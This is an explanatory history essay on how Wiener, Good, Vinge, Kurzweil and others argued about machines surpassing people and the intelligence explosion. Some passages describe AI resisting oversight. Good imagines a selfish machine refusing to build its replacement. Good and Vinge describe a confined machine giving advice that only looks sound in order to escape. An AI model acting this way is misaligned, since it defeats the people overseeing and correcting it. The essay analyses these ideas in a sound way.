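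In "Machines Smarter Than Men?", an interview published in *U.S. News & World Report* in February 1964, Wiener said that machines would not learn more than people for "a long time, if ever". Asked about the prediction that machines would become smarter than man, he answered that if man was not smarter than the machine, that was just too bad, but it would be suicide and not assassination. He also said that many experts expected "this" within a decade or so, but he seems to have meant the more sophisticated machines he had just been asked about.

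Wiener argued in 1964 that machines could reproduce, but he did not predict an intelligence explosion. His method was to copy a machine's behaviour without looking inside it. Suppose the machine's output is three times that of a standard device P plus twice that of another, Q. An engineer feeds the same random electrical noise to all three. With Wiener's standard devices, the square of each device's output averages 1, and the product of P's and Q's outputs averages 0. Multiplying the machine's output by P's and averaging therefore gives 3, and doing the same with Q gives 2. The engineer can use these two numbers to set a blank machine so that it behaves like the original, or the apparatus could make the settings automatically. Later copies would inherit any errors, so a line of machines could evolve. But Wiener offered the method only as proof that machines could reproduce, and nothing in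 it makes each machine better at designing the next.

Of the five claims, Wiener pressed only loss of control as a real danger. He told the interviewer that machines might "definitely" get the upper hand if people did not take a realistic attitude. He called the idea of robots taking over the earth science fiction, unless people decided to leave everything to "Tin Mike". In his 1964 book he expected the future to be "an ever more demanding struggle against the limitations of our intelligence", and he did not describe a singularity.

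That book also describes people who would willingly give up control, whom Wiener called gadget worshippers. They admire machines for being fast and accurate and for never talking back. He thought many of them also wanted to avoid responsibility for terrible decisions. He compared them with castaways who draw lots to decide whom to eat, and with the authorities who put some blank cartridges among a firing squad's live ones. People who would rather not decide can hand over control even to a machine with no intelligence.

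### What did he want people to do?

Wiener wanted people's understanding of machines to keep pace with the machines' performance, and he wanted people to think harder about what they asked machines for. In 1964 he warned that designers of goal-seeking machines would have to foresee every step of the process. But he had also said that learning machines do things their designers did not foresee, so it is hard to see how anyone could follow this advice completely.

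More practically, Wiener advised keeping a person involved while the machine was working. He said he would hate to ride in the first automatically steered car unless it had a handle to take control when he saw a tree ahead. The handle would help a passenger who had time to see the tree, but such a control would be little use on a machine that finished before anyone noticed a problem. Wiener also thought that "failsafe" devices, which make a machine break down in a harmless way, protected people only against dangers they had already recognised.

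Wiener proposed that translating machines should offer several versions of each sentence and let an expert choose among them. The expert would also teach the machine, and might eventually have little left to do. He thought expert supervision was even more important in medicine, where a machine that completed its diagnoses without a doctor would sooner or later cause many deaths. In war, he wanted machines to predict the results of pushing the button in different circumstances, and especially to identify when people should not push it.

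Wiener was wary of applying cybernetics to whole societies and thought people should test its ideas in engineering and biology first. He compared economics to the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules, because economic conditions change so much every ten years or so that old figures lose their meaning. Such changes count against Ashby's plan to connect an intelligence amplifier to a country's economy, since the machine might still be searching for a solution when the problem changed.

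Wiener told U.S. News & World Report that machines would take many more jobs, and that society could "no longer value a man by the jobs he does". He did not explain how people without work would earn a living. He did not think people could unlearn how to build the machines, and he compared that knowledge to the fruit that Adam and Eve ate. But he pointed out that people had held back from using new inventions before, and did not have to use a new weapon as soon as they had made it.

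## How did I. J. Good get from clever machines to an intelligence explosion?

I. J. Good argued that clever machines would lead to an intelligence explosion because they could take over the work of designing machines. Turing had left that work to human experimenters. Good thought a machine that was better than people at this work would design a better machine, which would design a better one still. He made this argument in a lecture in 1958 and published the best-known version in 1965.

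### Turing's statistician

Good trained in pure mathematics at Cambridge. He reported to Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, on 27 May 1941 (Zabell 2023, *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*). He spent two years there under Turing, working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, and then two years under Max Newman, working on a teleprinter cipher with the help of the high-speed Colossus machines.

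Turing taught Good a way to weigh evidence. To test a guess about a cipher machine's settings, the codebreakers divided the probability of the evidence if the guess was right by its probability if the guess was wrong. Turing took the logarithm of this ratio and multiplied it by 10 to get a score in units he called decibans. A clue that is twice as probable if the guess is right scores about 3 decibans. Ten such clues, if independent, add up to about 30, enough to multiply the odds by about 1,000. Good used the same measure twenty years later in his theory of how a machine could hold meaning.

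After the war Good worked at Manchester until 1948, then for British intelligence until 1959. Turing read the 1946 draft of Good's book on probability, so they clearly discussed statistics. There is much less evidence of what they said about thinking machines. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat writes that the two men talked at Bletchley about intelligent machines and an automatic chess player, but he does not report what either said. In 1950 Good heard Turing's Ratio Club talk on educating a computer. Good's own talk to the club, which Husbands and Holland date to October 1953, was on "Principles of Rational Judgement". Barrat does not credit Turing with the idea of an intelligence explosion, and when Good introduced it in his 1965 paper he cited only his own earlier work.

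### The perceptron lecture

The intelligence explosion appears on the last page of text in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a report based on a lecture Good gave at IBM in December 1958. Most of the report is about the perceptron, a network of artificial nerve cells that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed to recognise shapes. A grid of sensory points sent signals through randomly connected units to a set of possible responses. When the experimenter approved of a response, the machine strengthened the units that had produced it.

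Good was not very impressed with the perceptron's results. He reported that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and listed the choice of a good name first among Rosenblatt's contributions. But he liked the approach, because it might be possible to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. The machine could form a concept without its designer having to define it in advance.

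He also defined learning in a way that could apply to learning itself. An organisation with an aim learns if experience leads it to make changes that tend to improve its procedure. Its method for making these changes is also a procedure, which Good called "type II", and the organisation might learn to improve that too, "and so on". A chess player who stops losing with a bad opening has learned in the ordinary sense. One who finds a better way to study lost games has improved a type II procedure, and may learn faster from then on. Turing had touched on this when he imagined a machine that would work out better rules for weighing its experience, but Good made it a general scheme with no top level.

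Good then supposed that someone had designed a good enough machine, for perhaps $100 million, and put it to work designing a better one. At this point, he wrote, "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". People would hand all the problems of science and technology to the machines and no longer need to work. Whether the result was "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings, but he did not say how.

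Good thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", a phrase that recalls Turing's comparison of minds with atomic piles. He therefore expected people to go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. Simulating intelligence on ordinary computers would lengthen this transition and give people time to adapt, so he thought it especially important. He was too pessimistic about the usefulness of weaker machines, which people now rely on heavily, but a slower transition still gives people more time to notice problems.

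Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build a really useful artificial brain within a century. If so, he guessed it would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until sometime between about 1972 and 1988, counting from the lecture.

### From a lizard to Newton

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) started from Turing's 1950 paper and suggested a route to the explosion. He noted that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, and concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it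 to design a much larger and more economical one.

This argument uses the time each step took in evolution to estimate how hard that step would be for an engineer. That time may be a poor guide, because every ancestor had to survive and evolution involves no planning. Good remarked that a small lizard is totally unable to play draughts, yet engineers built machines that played draughts well long before they could build one that scrambled over rocks like a lizard.

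Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but he accepted that it might have one. A brain with more than a certain number of nerve cells might be too hard to organise, just as a business or a country can be too large. In that case, he thought the main hope of explosive progress would be specially bred men and women of genius, who might then find a way to remove the ceiling. An editor's note after the essay suggests a different limit, that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them.

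Good also considered a selfish machine that refused to design its replacement. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This would satisfy a machine that only wanted to survive, but not necessarily one that worried the changes might alter its aims.

Good hoped there would eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he thought the two machines would presumably agree at a summit conference to connect to each other, which would be "a possible route to world government". He guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978.

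### The ultraintelligent machine

Good's famous account of the intelligence explosion is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good gave little argument for this claim. He wrote that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve problems created by "microbes and men" as well as those it caused itself.

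Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that people quoting this passage often omit the condition about control, and usually the paper's opening sentence too.

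The condition is hard to satisfy. People could safely follow the machine's advice on control only if they already had reason to trust it, and a machine trying to escape control could offer advice that only looked sound. Even a partly trusted machine might help, because checking a plan is often easier than inventing one. But the advice would also have to work for the machine's successors, which by Good's own argument would soon be far more intelligent than the machine that gave it. Good stated a condition for the last invention to be safe, but gave no reason to expect that it would be met.

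Good tried to estimate the monetary value of an ultraintelligent machine. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, to build it.

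On these figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify the expense if success were certain to be good. If success might instead be equally bad, the cost hardly matters compared with which outcome is more likely, and Good did not discuss that in his calculation. For example, if a working machine had a 51 per cent chance of gaining the world a megakeynes and a 49 per cent chance of losing it one, the expected gain would be 20,000 keynes. If the two chances were reversed, the expected loss would be just as large.

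He also explained how machines might get from matching people to surpassing them. B. V. Bowden, a British computer pioneer, had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, then for twice the cost they could probably build an ultraintelligent one. This matters to his argument because a machine that only matched its designers might get stuck where they had. But he gave no evidence for the figure.

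In his conclusions, Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

### How a machine might hold meaning

Most of the 1965 paper is about the brain. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network with millions of units working at once, and he thought people would teach it partly by reward and punishment, as they would a child. He wanted to know how such a network could remember things and understand language.

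Good started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a concept corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of nerve cells that fire together. In Good's version, the assembly active at a given moment corresponds to what a person is conscious of. When it dies down, smaller groups within it, which he called subassemblies, stay active for a few more seconds and affect which assembly comes next. Someone who hears that the ice is thin may forget the exact words almost at once, but the subassemblies still active make thoughts of falling in more likely. Good suggested that a statement's meaning to a listener lies in these tendencies.

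He also suggested a formula for the meaning of a statement. For each assembly that might come next, divide its probability after the listener is told the statement is true by its probability after the listener is told it is false, then take the logarithm. If the thought of drowning comes next with a probability of 0.2 after "the ice is thin" and 0.02 after "the ice is not thin", the ratio is 10, which is 10 decibans in Turing's logarithmic unit. Good compared the statement with its denial, rather than with silence, so that the result would not depend on whether the listener already believed it.

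Meanings also save storage. If people can express every idea in 100 ways, a brain that linked statements instead of meanings would need 100 × 100, or 10,000, links for each pair of associated ideas. Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would need meanings for the same reason people do.

The explosion does not depend on this theory, which Good called speculative. But although many of his contemporaries doubted it, he correctly suggested that a neural network might learn what words mean through training, without anyone first solving all the problems of semantics. Today's language models, which are large neural networks, learned language this way.

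### Testing the argument

Good's argument for an explosion is only two sentences long and leaves some of its premises unstated. In full, it goes roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses the ablest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. A better machine is also a better designer, so it can design one that is better still.
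5. The gains do not shrink so fast that progress levels off.
6. So there will be an intelligence explosion.

Good's first premise defines an ultraintelligent machine, so the question is whether anyone can build one. A machine could beat everyone at chess, mathematics and languages and still be a poor engineer. It would not be ultraintelligent by Good's definition, and it might not set off an intelligence explosion.

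The second premise is true but incomplete, because making better computers also requires running experiments, building factories and waiting for results. Good's machine surpasses "any man", but designing a modern computer takes whole professions with decades of accumulated knowledge. A machine could be cleverer than each engineer in a company and still design worse products than the company. This objection is weaker if people can copy the machine, since a thousand copies could divide up the work much as a company does.

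If a cleverer designer always builds a cleverer machine, each generation of machines will be more intelligent than the last. Suppose people at level 100 on some scale of intelligence can build a machine at level 150. That machine must then build one above 150, because designers at level 100 could already build one at 150. The same reasoning applies to each machine that follows.

But endless improvement can level off if each gain is half the size of the last. If human designers are at level 100, and a designer at level x builds a machine at level 100 + x/2, the machines' levels are 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, and never reach 200. If a designer at level x instead builds a machine at level 1.5x, the levels are 150, 225, 337.5 and so on, and the tenth machine is at about 5,770. People would build the same first machine in both cases, so they could not tell from it which series they had started.

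Good's word "unquestionably" is therefore too strong. The fifth premise concerns how much harder machines become to design as they improve, and it does not follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Good was more careful in his 1962 essay, where he treated the possibility of a ceiling as something to bet on.

### How long would the generations take?

An explosion also has to be fast. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine takes two years to design its successor, and each later machine takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would then fit into four years.

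In general, suppose each machine designs s times as fast as the last, but each new design takes h times as much work. Each generation then takes h/s times as long as the last. If machines become three times as fast and the work grows by half, h/s is 1.5/3, so each generation takes half as long as the last. If the work grows by the same factor as the machines' speed, every generation takes two years. If machines become 1.5 times as fast but the work doubles, each generation takes a third longer than the last.

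Another possibility is that machines can speed up only part of the work. In the last row of the table, building and testing take one year in every generation, while the rest of the work starts at one year and halves with each generation.

| What happens from one generation to the next | First generation | Second | Tenth | First ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time halves | 2 years | 1 year | 1.4 days | 4.0 years |
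| Work grows as fast as speed | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 20 years |
| Work grows faster than speed | 2 years | 2.7 years | 27 years | 101 years |
| Half of the first generation's time cannot shrink | 2 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 years | 12 years |

Only the first row describes a runaway process, and it must eventually break down, since no real machine can design its successor instantly. In the last row, progress speeds up at first and then settles at one generation a year. If each generation were much more intelligent than the last, ten of them in 12 years would still transform the world. But people would have about a year to examine each machine before the next one arrived, which is much closer to the slower transition Good wanted in 1959.

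### Chalmers's restatement and Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that there will be human-level AI, that this will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that this will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only if it isn't prevented, for example by a disaster or a decision not to build the machines.

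Chalmers also supplied an assumption missing from Good's reply to Bowden, that people can improve on human-level AI only if they built it by a method they can extend. Having children reliably produces human intelligence, but parents cannot produce a much cleverer child by trying a little harder. If people reach human-level AI by writing or training programs, they can probably keep improving those programs. This supports Good's view that parity would not last long, but not his estimate of double the cost.

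For the later steps, Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent can always design one that is another 10 per cent more intelligent, growth never levels off. In support, he pointed out that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person did not. The example shows that small differences in ability can have large effects. But Turing worked when the basic ideas of computing were still undiscovered, so his success is weak evidence that the next improvement will be as easy as the last.

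David Thorstad argued against this assumption in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He said that such a strong claim about sustained growth needs strong evidence, and that there are good reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that new ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues had found that keeping up the doubling of the number of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

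A defender of Good can use the same figures. Over roughly that period, the number of researchers doubled about four times, while the number of components on a chip doubled about twenty times. Unlike human researchers, machine researchers might become more numerous as chips improve. If each doubling of components also doubled the number of machine researchers that people could run, the supply of research would grow much faster than the difficulty. This reply is serious, but it assumes that machines can do all of the research and that twice as many components support twice as many researchers.

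Thorstad also argued that progress depends on several things, so the slowest can hold back the rest, and that computers eventually reach limits on energy, materials and the size of their parts. The last row of the table shows how much difference a bottleneck can make. Physical limits are certain to stop the growth somewhere, but this is a weak objection to an intelligence explosion unless they stop it near the human level. Brains fit inside a skull and use about as much power as a dim light bulb, so it would be surprising if nothing much better were physically possible.

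His remaining objection is that enormous increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance. In chess, for example, each doubling has tended to add a similar number of rating points. But whether such gains look small depends on the scale. On the usual chess scale, a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1 against the weaker player, and an 800-point lead means about 100 to 1, so a steady rise in points is an exponential rise in the odds. Predicting an explosion requires knowing how much each improvement speeds up research on the next, which chess ratings do not measure.

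Thorstad's objections show that Good's conclusion depends on how fast the ability to do research grows compared with the difficulty of the research, which Good never estimated. The objections do not rule out an intelligence explosion, but someone who accepts everything in Good's two sentences could still reasonably expect progress to speed up for a while and then slow down.

### What was new in Good's argument

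Good combined ideas similar to those of Turing, von Neumann and Ashby into a loop in which a machine uses its superior intelligence to design the next machine, so each gain helps to produce another. None of the machines that the other three described designs its own successor.

Good's citations give little sign that he took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Turing, von Neumann or the cyberneticists. His 1959 references include Ashby, von Neumann, and McCulloch and Pitts, but he cited them on other subjects. He cited Ashby for the idea that a machine's initial wiring can be largely random, and von Neumann on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Turing is not in that list, although Good began his 1962 essay with him. The 1965 references include Ashby's *Design for a Brain*, but nothing by Turing, von Neumann or Wiener.

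For the explosion itself, Good cited three earlier pieces of his own. The oldest, a 1951 book review, suggested that a machine would probably overtake people intellectually once it could do its own programming. Good also described the explosion in his perceptron lecture in December 1958. Barrat's account is therefore misleading when it says that IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron in 1960 and that the idea of the explosion began with talks he gave two years later. Barrat may still be right that neural networks prompted the idea, since it appears in the 1958 lecture.

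Good could have picked up ideas in conversation without citing them. He had known Turing well and belonged to the same club as Ashby, and he might not have thought a remark over dinner needed a reference. The safest conclusion is that the people he worked among had most of the ideas, and that he was the one who combined them in print.

### The forecast and the evidence of 2026

The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. Good's guess of 1978 was wrong, as was the range he gave in 1959. His 1965 forecast was only that such a machine would more likely than not be built by the end of the century, so its failure does not show that he was unreasonable to make it. The failure also does not count against his claim about what would happen once such a machine existed.

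By 2026, machines were doing part of the work that Good had expected them to take over. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic said its own models made the ratings, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

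Machines can lead a quarter of the work without speeding up the whole by a large factor. If they did 26 per cent of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74 per cent as long, and progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has also said in a system card, the safety report it publishes with a new model, that it had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two findings are consistent, since the share of work that machines lead can rise quickly while the slower parts still limit overall progress.

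This evidence supports Good's view that machines can do the work of designing machines. It also shows that they can start before they surpass people at everything, so the loop may begin gradually rather than with a single ultraintelligent machine. But it does not test his assumption that the gains will not shrink. Testing that would require measuring how much each new model speeds up work on the next, and whether this effect grows or fades over several generations.

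### Good's later doubts

Good seems to have become much more pessimistic late in life. The evidence is second-hand and comes from Barrat. After Good died in 2009, Barrat visited Virginia Tech, where Good had taught. Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy of a biographical note Good wrote in 1998, when he received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award. Good had submitted the note, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony.

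The note is in the third person. As Barrat quotes it, Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, said he had written it during the Cold War, and added that "he now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings.

Good had never been simply an optimist, so his later pessimism was less of a U-turn than Barrat suggests. He had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959, and in 1965 he had said the value of the machine might be negative. But he did change his mind about which outcome was more likely. In 1962 he had imagined the American and Russian machines settling their countries' rivalry by joining together. By 1998 he thought this kind of rivalry would stop people from keeping the machines under control.

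## How did these writings become the ancestry of the Singularity?

Early writings on superior machines became the ancestry of the Singularity largely through an essay that Vinge presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He quoted Ulam's sentence about von Neumann next to Good's paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine, and later writers have often quoted the two together. By then, artificial intelligence researchers had been discussing self-improving machines for almost forty years.

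### A new name for the field

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Claude Shannon, the mathematician Marvin Minsky and the IBM engineer Nathaniel Rochester asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. In their proposal, they named the field "artificial intelligence".

"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) lists self-improvement as one of its seven topics. It says that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and it proposes studying schemes that people had already suggested for this. It does not say that the improvements would speed up or that the machine would overtake people, so on the five claims it goes no further than parity.

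"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) is based on the conjecture that people can, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Von Neumann had been much less sure of this in his 1948 lecture at the Hixon Symposium. John McCarthy, who co-wrote the proposal, attended the symposium as a student and later said that it first interested him in intelligent machines. He therefore owed something directly to von Neumann, though not the idea of machines surpassing people.

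McCarthy was less friendly to Wiener. Decades later, in a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that one reason for inventing the term "artificial intelligence" was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought cybernetics concentrated too much on analog feedback, and he wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. *John McCarthy and the ‘AI’ schism from ‘cybernetics’* (2024) reprints the passage.

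Despite the new name, cyberneticists came to Dartmouth in 1956. The online history *Intelligence is not Artificial* lists Ashby, McCulloch and Julian Bigelow among them. It attributes Wiener's absence to the workshop being a reaction against cybernetics, which fits McCarthy's remark but not the guest list. McCarthy and Shannon were also editing *Automata Studies*, the collection in which Ashby published his paper on the intelligence amplifier. McCarthy therefore knew the argument that a machine could exceed its designer, whether or not he agreed with it.

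*On AI vs/as cybernetics*, a short online comment, points out that Wiener's interests in statistics, pattern recognition and control came to dominate the field McCarthy had named "artificial intelligence", although McCarthy himself had stressed logic. The change of name from "cybernetics" may still have made it easier for later students of AI to overlook what the cyberneticists had written.

### Self-improvement from Minsky to Moravec

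Minsky returned to self-improvement in a 1966 article for *Scientific American*. Once programs had a genuine capacity to improve themselves, he wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin", and the world would not be the same. He admitted that it was hard to say how close this threshold was. He expected such a machine to improve both itself and its model of itself. With such a model, a program can predict the effects of changes to itself and skip most of the bad ones, instead of testing every change. Turing had mentioned this ability to predict in 1950, but had not said that a rapid process would follow. Minsky credited nobody in the passage.

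Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of machine learning, turned the idea into a mathematical model in 1985. He had spent the whole summer of 1956 at Dartmouth and, according to *Intelligence is not Artificial*, had been president of a science fiction club at the University of Chicago.

In Solomonoff's model, people spend a fixed sum each year on machines that do the work of computer scientists. These machines make computing cheaper, so the next year's money buys more of them, and they lower the price further. Growth is faster than exponential, and the model reaches infinity on a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". This is a mathematical pole, like the one in the population forecast for 2026, and he took it as a sign that the equations would break down before then.

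Solomonoff also chose a better benchmark than Good's "any man". His later milestones were a machine about as capable as the whole computer science community, and then one many times more capable. A machine that reached the first milestone could clearly take over the design of its successors.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10 trillion operations a second to match a person. He based this on a comparison of the retina, whose work engineers could roughly imitate, with the rest of the brain. Von Neumann had made similar comparisons of brains and computers, but Moravec also extended the trend in the price of computing to predict when machines would reach the required speed. He expected a supercomputer to do so by about 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030. He thought that machines would then surpass people, and he affectionately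 described them as humanity's children.

### Vinge's Singularity

Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, came to the subject through fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!", published in the magazine *Analog* in March 1966, is about a chimpanzee whose mind is amplified by a computer. He later recalled proposing a sequel about the first human with such an amplifier. The editor, John W. Campbell, replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story, presumably because no ordinary author could imagine what such a mind would think.

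In January 1983 Vinge extended this difficulty for novelists to history, writing in *Omni* magazine that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity". He compared it to the centre of a black hole. He did not mention von Neumann or Good in that passage.

Vinge's 1993 essay made a firmer forecast, that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it might happen: a computer could become superhumanly intelligent, a large network could "wake up", people could become closely joined to their computers, or biologists could improve the human brain.

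Vinge's argument for runaway growth in intelligence starts with evolution. Natural selection tests a new design by letting animals live or die. People can imagine what would happen and discard most bad ideas without trying them, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection does. Superhuman minds would run such simulations much faster than people do, and could use them to design a still more intelligent mind in even less time.

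The last step came from Good, whose paragraph Vinge quoted, including the condition about control. Vinge thought Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that the kind of machine Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

Vinge defined the Singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He meant the failure of human forecasts that would result from the rapid change this runaway causes. Someone could accept the runaway but doubt that forecasts would fail, since a very intelligent machine might still have to obey predictable limits on energy and materials.

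Vinge needed both of the texts he quoted for this definition. He took the break in human affairs from Ulam's sentence and the superior minds, which he considered essential, from Good's paragraph. His essay also makes all five of the claims that later accounts tend to conflate, whereas none of the pioneers made all five in a single text.

Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never come. In 1992 he had heard of a workshop where a minority of participants put the largest computers within a factor of 1,000 of the human brain. Others suspected that single nerve cells did far more than people believed, which could make the gap as large as a factor of 10 billion. If computing power doubled every 18 months, engineers would close the first gap in about 15 years and the second in about 50, well after his latest date of 2030. Vinge thought the trend might not last that long. People might fail to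 automate hardware design, so that performance levelled off and nothing ever "woke up". His forecast therefore depended, like Good's argument, on machines taking over design.

Vinge thought that if the Singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it. He argued that the economic and military advantages of automation were so great that a law against it would only ensure that someone else developed it first. Von Neumann had said much the same about banning dangerous technologies in a 1955 essay, but Vinge did not cite it.

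Vinge also did not think people could keep such a machine locked up and simply use its answers. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Each hour of the masters' time would give the prisoner about 114 years to devise "helpful advice" that led to escape. Vinge called a human-like mind running this fast only "weak superhumanity". A dog's mind would not reach human insights even if it ran for a thousand years, and he expected strong superhumanity to differ from human minds in a similar way.

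The argument shows that confinement gets harder as the difference in speed grows, but it assumes that the prisoner wants to get out and that the masters act on advice they cannot check. The masters could instead ask only for answers that are easy to verify, such as the factors of a large number, though this would make the machine much less useful.

Vinge also recommended "intelligence amplification", by which he meant teams of people and computers, better interfaces and the Internet. The phrase is close to Ashby's, but Ashby's amplifier was a machine that would search for solutions by itself, and Vinge's essay doesn't refer to him. Vinge had hoped this route would be clearly safer, but admitted it might not be, because it could create "a rather sinister elite". He listed human extinction among the possible outcomes of the Singularity, and wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable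 watching it from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

### Kurzweil's exponential curve

Kurzweil cited many of the same forerunners in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), including von Neumann, Good, Moravec and Vinge. But he based his case mainly on the price of computing, which he traced back through integrated circuits, transistors, vacuum tubes and relays to the mechanical calculators of 1900. Each technology had taken over as the previous one approached its limits, so he expected the exponential trend to outlast the silicon chip.

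Kurzweil based his date for the Singularity, 2045, on a calculation about hardware. He put the capacity of a human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which makes 10²⁶ for ten billion people. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines would perform 10³⁵ calculations a second, a billion times as many as all human brains together.

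This calculation does not require machines to design machines. Human engineers had kept the trend going for a century, and the calculation would still hold if they kept it going for another forty years. Kurzweil did expect machines to improve themselves, but he treated this as a late stage of a process already under way, whereas Good treated it as the event that started everything.

The calculation also equates computing capacity with intelligence, which von Neumann did not do with his own figures. Kurzweil's foreword to *The Computer and the Brain* nevertheless presents von Neumann as a prophet of the Singularity, which von Neumann's own text does not mention.

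Kurzweil was also much more optimistic than Vinge. He expected people to merge with their machines, so the superior minds of the future would still be human. He gave little attention to loss of control.

### Back to Good

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and its risks, helped separate Good's argument from these others. In 2007 he distinguished three schools of thought that all used the word "Singularity". The first, which he associated with Kurzweil, held that change would accelerate along predictable curves. The second, Vinge's, held that nobody could see past the arrival of superior minds. The third was Good's intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky pointed out that strong versions of these views contradict one another, since a future that follows predictable curves can't also be unpredictable.

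*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) opens with Good's paragraph. Yudkowsky asked how much further improvement a mind gets from reinvesting its intelligence in itself, which Good's argument had left out. He looked for evidence in areas such as the evolution of human ancestors, discussed whether an explosion would happen in one place or across many, and ended by calling the subject an open problem. He thought an explosion likely, but was considerably less certain than Good, who had written "unquestionably".

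In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Good might have been the first to state the essentials of the scenario. Bostrom mostly avoided the word "singularity" because he thought it had acquired too many meanings and too much utopian feeling. He proposed that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort people and machines put into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. If the machine does all the work, its intelligence grows exponentially when the difficulty stays constant, but by only a fixed amount each year when the difficulty rises in proportion to its intelligence.

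Bostrom also cited Turing's child machine and described it accurately. He took Turing to mean a machine with a more or less fixed structure that accumulates knowledge, and contrasted it with a "seed AI", which could improve its own structure and so, unlike the child machine, start Good's intelligence explosion.

### Did later writers inherit the idea?

In one account, the idea passed from Turing's circle to Good and from Good to Vinge. In another, later writers reached it independently, often through science fiction, and looked for famous forebears afterwards. McCarthy was suspicious of the first kind of story. He complained in his review that a contributor to the book had credited AI's founders with many influences, when several of those had influenced McCarthy only negatively. He wrote that someone would have to ask the people concerned to settle the matter.

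Few of the links from Turing to Vinge pass that test. Good knew Turing well, but did not cite him for the idea of an intelligence explosion. The evidence for a link between Good and Vinge is slightly better. In a note to his 1993 essay, Vinge said he clearly remembered hearing in the 1960s about Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us, but could not find where Good had published it. If his memory was right, one of Good's ideas had reached him before he wrote about a singularity. But the rule is about ethics, so knowing it does not show that he had read about an intelligence explosion.

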